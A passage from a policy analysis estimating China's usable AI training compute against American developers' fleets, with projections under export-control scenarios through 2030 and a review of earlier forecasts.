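If the tenth of the compute inside China consisted of Ascend chips, Cunningham's lower utilisation figure for those chips would reduce 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁶, or two thirds of Grok 4's training compute. Under the assumptions of the reinforcement-learning example above, the whole 2025 pool would provide 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 8.5 × 10²⁶.

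VNET's campus, with 123,000 H100e, could complete a Grok 4-scale run in about 136 days if one developer had all of it. Horinger would take about eleven months for the same run at the utilisation Cunningham assumes for Ascends. A 2026-scale run would take VNET's campus a year and a half, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e, could complete that 2026-scale run in about 45 days.

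These comparisons show what the pool could train. The largest known training run by a Chinese developer on domestic chips, Meituan's LongCat 2.0, used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

China may not need a run as large as the biggest American ones to produce a competitive model. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, 21,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 2025 pool, could complete a run of that size in 100 days. The runs with the most compute did not always produce the best models, though this has probably become less true as developers have learned to use reinforcement learning at larger scales.

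### Checking the method

These numbers can be checked against Grunewald's forecast that China would acquire chips equivalent to about 320,000 B300s in 2026. He estimated that these chips could train about six Grok 4-scale models at once.

Those chips equal 0.8 or 1.1 million H100e, depending on the version of the unit. Dividing by the 167,000 H100e that one run needs gives:

0.8 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 4.8 runs

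1.1 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 6.5 runs

Epoch AI's chip-hours for Grok 4 give 7.8 runs at the lower conversion rate. Grunewald's figure of six is in the middle of these results, so his arithmetic is sound. However, he expected most of the chips to be licensed H200s, and few of those have reached the mainland.

His claim assumes that every chip is available for training. Training six models would still be less demanding than a single run six times as large, because each model would need only about 133,000 H100e, roughly the size of VNET's campus. Six developers could each train one without linking their data centres.

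The formula also agrees with a calculation for American data centres. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month, also at 16-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The formula gives 20 runs a month for a site of that size.

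### What a single developer has

A leading developer uses only a small part of its compute for a final training run, so China's pool looks strong compared with one run but less so compared with a developer's whole fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving their models.

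| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as there was in all of China (1.8 million H100e). The five together had about 6.1 million, more than twice what China could use even with rented capacity.

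The OpenAI figure is better supported than most because the company disclosed its data-centre power, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or 480 GB200s with the computing power of 1,210 H100s. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the main one. The main risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the fleet was just over 1 million H100e.

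The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than IFP estimates for all of China a year later. DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's total, so the usable fraction matters for American compute too.

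However, American companies can move compute between themselves quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of the second. The contract covered compute equal to more than a tenth of China's 2025 pool.

The explorer does not cover Chinese developers, and dividing the American total by China's whole pool understates how far behind individual Chinese developers are. If DeepSeek has about 7% of the national total, as the AI Futures Project's estimates imply, it had about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had nearly nine times as much. If the five largest Chinese developers controlled a third of the pool, their American counterparts had 6.5 times as much compute, or almost 11 times as much if the Chinese share was a fifth.

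Company accounts show a wider gap for smaller firms. According to the Hong Kong listing documents that Denain and Wu used, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. At $2 an hour each, MiniMax's budget would keep about 8,000 H100s running all year. Grok 4's final training run alone would have cost more than three times that budget, so MiniMax could not have paid for it however many chips China had.

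### One model or a research programme

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went on work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

We can use these shares to estimate how much compute a whole research programme would need. Training a Grok 4-scale model for 100 days uses as much compute as about 46,000 H100e running for a year. If that were 9.6% of the programme's compute, the programme would need 477,000 H100e running all year. The table gives the results as shares of China's compute at the end of 2025, assuming one large model a year.

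| Size of final run | Pool | Final run only, for 100 days | Whole programme all year, OpenAI's share | Whole programme all year, MiniMax's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 2.8 million | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 1.8 million | 9% | 26% | 11% |
| 2026 estimate (2 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | 2.8 million | 24% | 67% | 29% |
| 2026 estimate (2 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | 1.8 million | 37% | 105% | 45% |

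China could thus have enough compute for one frontier-scale run but not for the wider programme that normally goes with it. At OpenAI's ratio, a programme built around a 2026-scale model would need more compute than all the chips in China could provide, even without counting the compute needed to run the model for users.

A Chinese developer might need less compute than the leading companies if they have already shown which ideas work, because it could skip many of the experiments and use more of its compute for the final run. MiniMax's higher share of compute used for final runs fits this theory, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is also weaker evidence than it seems, because about 40% of its training compute went to a video model. Without its video models, the share falls to 12.2%, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. They consider the evidence inconclusive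 because it covers only three companies.

Experiments also suit China's scattered chips better than a large training run does. Most experiments are small enough to run on a few hundred or a few thousand chips, so they can be spread across separate data centres without fast links between them. But the chips belong to many companies, and each would have to give up its own research or services.

The right comparison depends on the policy's aim. If the aim is to stop China from training any model larger than Grok 4, the relevant comparison is with a single training run, and on these numbers chip controls would probably fail. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, the size of whole fleets matters more. Parrack argues that a compute advantage increasingly leads to faster research, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. One exceptional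 training run would not give China that advantage in research speed.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. At a usable fraction of 30%, a Chinese national project would have had about 854,000 H100e at the end of 2025, almost exactly what OpenAI used for research and development, which was half its fleet. China would have had to disrupt much of its AI industry to match the research compute of this one American company. The other four in Epoch AI's table had another 4.4 million H100e combined.

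## Whether the pool keeps pace with the frontier

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to figures Epoch AI updated in November 2026. In the most detailed forecast, China's pool almost doubles in 2027. At those rates, a single frontier run would soon need more compute than all of China can use, even if China lost no chips.

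### A forecast for 2027

A projection takes the pool one year at a time:

next year's pool = this year's pool − retired chips + new chips from each channel + change in rented capacity

Rented capacity appears as a change because it doesn't accumulate as purchased chips do. A lease can end, while a chip that a Chinese company bought in 2025 may still be running in 2027.

IFP forecast in October that China's pool would grow 1.9-fold, from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. It expected rented capacity to rise from about 1 million to 2.8 million. The forecast assumes that trends from before the November rule on remote access continue.

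The table gives a rough breakdown in millions of H100e, based on the 65% share that ServerNews reports American-designed chips would have in 2027. I made it assuming that all the rented chips are American designs and that China had about 550,000 H100e of legally imported chips at the end of 2026. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the pool | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Increase |
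|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Foreign chips inside China | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

Nearly three quarters of the increase consists of foreign chips, so the forecast depends heavily on what the US government does. If rented capacity stayed at 1.1 million H100e, the pool would grow 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Chip failures affect the forecast less. At a loss rate of 10% a year, failures would remove about 350,000 H100e inside China during 2027, and the pool would need 4.55 million H100e of new capacity, rather than 4.2 million, to reach 8.8 million.

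### When a frontier run outgrows the pool

Suppose the usable part of the pool can do more than one frontier run, but the frontier is growing faster. The time until a frontier run needs the whole usable pool is:

years = ln(usable pool ÷ frontier run) ÷ ln(frontier growth ÷ pool growth)

The first logarithm measures how far ahead the pool is, and the second how much of that lead disappears each year.

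At the end of 2025, the whole pool of 2.8 million H100e could perform 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is 4.25 times the working figure of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, which would have started training around then. If the compute used in a frontier run grows fivefold a year and the pool grows 1.9-fold, the ratio falls by a factor of 2.6 each year, to 1.6 after one year and 0.6 after two. The pool's 100-day output would equal one frontier run after about a year and a half, in mid-2027.

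The table repeats the calculation for three frontier growth rates. Fivefold is the measured trend, and fourfold is the low end of the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for it. The last column uses 2.5-fold, the rate at which the compute of newly sold chips is growing worldwide. Each date is the start of the first frontier run that would need the whole usable pool.

| Usable fraction | Frontier grows 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
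|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Spring 2031 |
| 50% | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 30% | Spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 10% | Before 2026 | Before 2026 | Before 2026 |

If 10% of the pool is usable, the fivefold trend implies that frontier training overtook that share in early 2025. This fits the one large run with a published compute estimate, xAI's Grok 4. If the pool grew 1.9-fold in 2025, a tenth of it at the start of that year could have done about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4.

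Doubling either the usable fraction or the national pool delays the crossing by nine months if the frontier grows fivefold a year, 11 months if it grows fourfold and two and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold. On the measured trend, even a twofold error in counting China's chips would therefore move the date by less than a year. Starting from IFP's 4.6 million at the end of 2026, instead of ChinaTalk's figure for 2025, makes the dates in the fivefold column about two months earlier.

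The 100-day limit may understate how much compute China could put into a training run. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. A Chinese developer that trained for nine months could use 2.7 times as much compute as in 100 days, which would delay the crossing by about a year on the fivefold trend.

### Why the frontier may slow down

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer that waits can use better chips and methods, so beyond about nine months, starting later is usually better than training for longer. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without the 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

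Money is probably the tighter limit. The cost of frontier training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2-fold a year, almost exactly the measured rate. But the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by only about 70% a year. If training budgets grew at that rate, training compute would grow 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5-fold a year.

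The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, compared with threefold for the world stock in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

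Sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. OpenAI's plans already imply some slowing. It expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute perhaps 3.3-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt.

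Electricity could hold back American developers more than Chinese ones. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips, but China is mainly short of the chips themselves. Even a million H100e of Ascends would need only about 2 gigawatts.

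The US is still building data centres quickly. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. That is slightly more than IFP estimates for all the chips in China at the end of 2026.

Developers might also slow down on purpose. Parrack discusses "pacing", or running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute. Safety incidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through forced pauses and a cancelled release. On the fivefold trend, a three-month pause at every frontier developer would delay the crossing by about five months, because China's pool would keep growing in the meantime.

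Most of these limits would take effect too late to keep a frontier run within China's reach, but they would greatly reduce the frontier's lead over the pool. If the pool grew 1.9-fold a year and the frontier fivefold, a frontier run at the start of 2030 would need 11 times the entire pool. If frontier growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year from the start of 2028, that run would need just under three times the pool.

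### Four paths through 2027

The November rule has already made IFP's forecast doubtful. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already ordered, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Damac, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia computing capacity to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. 정 reports that Z.ai is having difficulty with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November.

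The table shows four possible outcomes for the end of 2027, in thousands of H100e. Each starts from IFP's estimate of 3.5 million H100e in China at the end of 2026, less 10% for failures. The inflows are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

| Channel | Strict enforcement | Leaky enforcement | Resumed legal sales | Faster Chinese memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips still running | 3,150 | 3,150 | 3,150 | 3,150 |
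| New Chinese-made chips | 950 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,450 |
| Newly smuggled chips | 100 | 550 | 300 | 550 |
| New legal imports | 0 | 0 | 890 | 0 |
| Rented abroad | 200 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Total | 4,400 | 5,900 | 6,540 | 6,250 |
| Growth during 2027 | 0.96× | 1.28× | 1.42× | 1.36× |

With strict enforcement, Chinese companies lose most of their rented capacity and smuggling falls to a fifth of its recent pace. The pool then shrinks slightly, because domestic production doesn't quite replace the lost rentals and broken chips. Domestic chips contribute 950,000 H100e, assuming that Huawei can no longer get foreign memory. That total consists of roughly 350,000 H100e of Ascends with Chinese HBM, 380,000 of Ascends with cheaper memory and 220,000 of chips from other manufacturers.

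Under leaky enforcement, rentals stay at their 2026 level, with front companies and data centres in the United States replacing some of the compute that customers lose in Southeast Asia. Smuggling continues at about the pace the evidence suggests for 2025 and 2026. Some HBM also gets through, which adds 150,000 H100e to domestic production.

The resumed-sales column assumes that China buys as many H200s as the US cap would allow, which it did not do in 2026, and that legal supply displaces some smuggling. It doesn't lower the figure for Chinese production. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that Huawei can't meet domestic demand anyway and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for it. If the US government also licensed rentals up to IFP's 2.8 million, the total would be about 8.2 million, close to the original forecast.

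Faster memory production would make less difference in 2027 than changes in enforcement or legal sales. Doubling the supply of Chinese HBM would add only 350,000 H100e because that supply is so small. New memory wafers also take about five months to become finished Ascend chips, so many of those started in the second half of the year wouldn't be ready until 2028.

If frontier compute keeps growing at the measured rate, no column has enough chips for a 100-day frontier run. A run starting at the beginning of 2028 would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 16.7 million H100e for 100 days. Training for nine months would cut that to 6.2 million H100e, which is still more than the total in the strict or leaky column and nearly all of the total in each of the other two. If frontier compute had grown only 2.5-fold a year since the start of 2026, the run would need 4.2 million H100e for 100 days, about 95% of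 the pool under strict enforcement and 64% with resumed sales.

### The American lead to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, tests two US policies over a longer period. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the US government cracks down on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of that available to Chinese firms.

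| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Robust enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

In 2027 the choice of policy changes China's relative position by a factor of about 1.7. The sketch above gives a similar result. China has 1.5 times as much compute if sales resume as it does under strict enforcement, or 1.9 times as much if rentals also expand. By 2030 China's own factories matter as much as policy does. The United States has the same fivefold lead under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production as it does under a transactional policy with weak Chinese production.

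The case for enforcement therefore depends partly on whether controls speed up Chinese production. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and other critics of controls argue that they do. If the critics were entirely right, and enforcement turned weak Chinese production into strong production, enforcement would gain the United States nothing by 2030, though the American lead would still be much larger in 2027.

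There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so strong. IFP expects Beijing to support its chip industry whatever Washington does. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project argues that enforcement can slow production if it covers manufacturing equipment and components. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if US enforcement remains mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if it becomes robust. AI Futures Project also expects the crucial period for AI to be 2027 and 2028, but agrees that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s instead.

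Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome falls somewhere between its two scenarios. The United States may not fully enforce its controls for fear of Chinese retaliation, while China keeps pursuing self-reliance. China could then end up with a stronger chip industry without the United States getting the full benefit of its controls.

### What Chinese memory allows

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e of chips in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That would be roughly eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026, but only about 1% of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to reach nearly 100 million H100e.

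Two ratios explain why so much growth gains so little ground:

2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

China's memory makers catch up quickly in this model. CXMT's monthly HBM capacity rises from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and a larger share of its chips work. But Nvidia's newer processors do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, which cancels much of the gain, so extra memory does less each year to help Huawei keep pace unless its processors also improve.

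Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. China may therefore fall behind more slowly in running models than in training them.

Smuggled memory could raise these figures considerably. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls that implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price. But that is only about $4,000 for each of the extra 10 million H100e, whereas smuggled Nvidia servers sold in China for about $22,700 per H100e in 2025. The gap would be narrower in practice, because Huawei would also have to pay for processors and packaging, and chip prices will fall by 2028. Still, a dollar spent on smuggled memory may add more compute to the pool than a dollar spent on smuggled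 chips, which is a reason for enforcement to cover both.

Epoch AI considers a deliberately optimistic case for 2030 in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100e that year, more than IFP expects China's entire pool to contain at the end of 2027. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

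### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts are old enough to compare with later estimates. For Huawei, the later estimates are Epoch AI's, and its estimates for 2026 cover a year that has not quite ended.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's target for 2025, cited by Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 chips | 800,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei in 2025 | 800,000 chips | 800,000 |
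| Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei in 2026 | 2 million chips | 1.5 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's in 2026 | 4% | Just under 4% |
| IFP, Huawei in 2026 | 155,000–400,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e |
| Grunewald, H200s exported in 2026 | 890,000 | 40,000 on the mainland |

The 400,000 figure comes from Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They warned that Huawei might make even fewer chips than its reported target, but it seems to have made twice that target. They also predicted more broadly that China would remain at least one generation behind in hardware, which has held up. They thought China could match Western memory bandwidth as early as the next generation of chips if recent progress continued, though controls on HBM stood in the way. Huawei's next-generation 950DT fell far short,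 reaching 4 terabytes per second against 22 for Nvidia's Rubin.

McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations was the most accurate. It presented its chip numbers as very aggressive assumptions rather than expectations, but its 2025 number now looks like an ordinary central estimate. It overestimated the number of chips in 2026 by a third but was right about Huawei's share of compute, which McGuire expects to fall to 2% in 2027.

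IFP's forecast, as reported by the Hudson Institute, put Huawei at 1% to 2% of American output in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, the low end was too low by a factor of nearly six and the high end by a factor of 2.2. IFP and SemiAnalysis both underestimated Huawei in 2026, as CNAS had underestimated smuggling in 2023. The H200 forecast was too high because Beijing didn't let the chips in.

The record of forecasts is short, but it suggests that forecasters underestimate what Chinese companies can do without permission and overestimate what governments will permit. An estimate for 2027 should therefore have a wider range above its central figures for Chinese production and smuggling than below them. It should also include separate scenarios for approval and refusal of licensed rentals, as it should for legal sales. Underestimates and overestimates can cancel out in a national total, so a forecast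 of the total may be right even if the forecasts for individual channels are badly wrong.

### Falling behind while passing fixed levels

A pool that falls further behind the frontier every year can still reach any fixed level of training compute, provided it keeps growing. The time this takes does not depend on the frontier at all:

years = ln(fixed level ÷ usable pool) ÷ ln(pool growth)

A tenth of IFP's 4.6 million H100e could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If the pool grows 1.9-fold a year, that tenth will be able to match a 2026 frontier run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2027. If the pool grows 1.28-fold a year, the rate under leaky enforcement, it will take until mid-2028.

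The pool's growth rate matters much more for higher compute levels. A tenth of the pool could do a run of 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2030 at the faster rate, but not until 2035 at the slower one. By early 2030, a frontier run would be roughly 30 to 150 times that size, depending on whether frontier growth slows to 2.5-fold a year in 2028 or continues at fivefold.

Strict enforcement could stop the pool from growing for a year or two, but probably not for longer if Chinese memory production expands as planned. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, a tenth of the chips Huawei makes that year could perform 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That would be around twice the working figure for a 2026 frontier run, even without counting foreign or older chips.

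If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the risk depends on when China can train a model that has it, however far ahead American models are by then. Better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so China could reach it with a smaller pool than the first developer needed. Controls can only delay this, but they can do more to preserve an American lead, since the ratio of American to Chinese compute could stay large for years.

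Chinese models have so far stayed much closer to the frontier than China's compute would suggest. IFP estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that is equivalent to a 21-month lead. But according to ServerNews, IFP puts the best Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind and cites distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) as a main reason. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its chip controls and cracks down on distillation.
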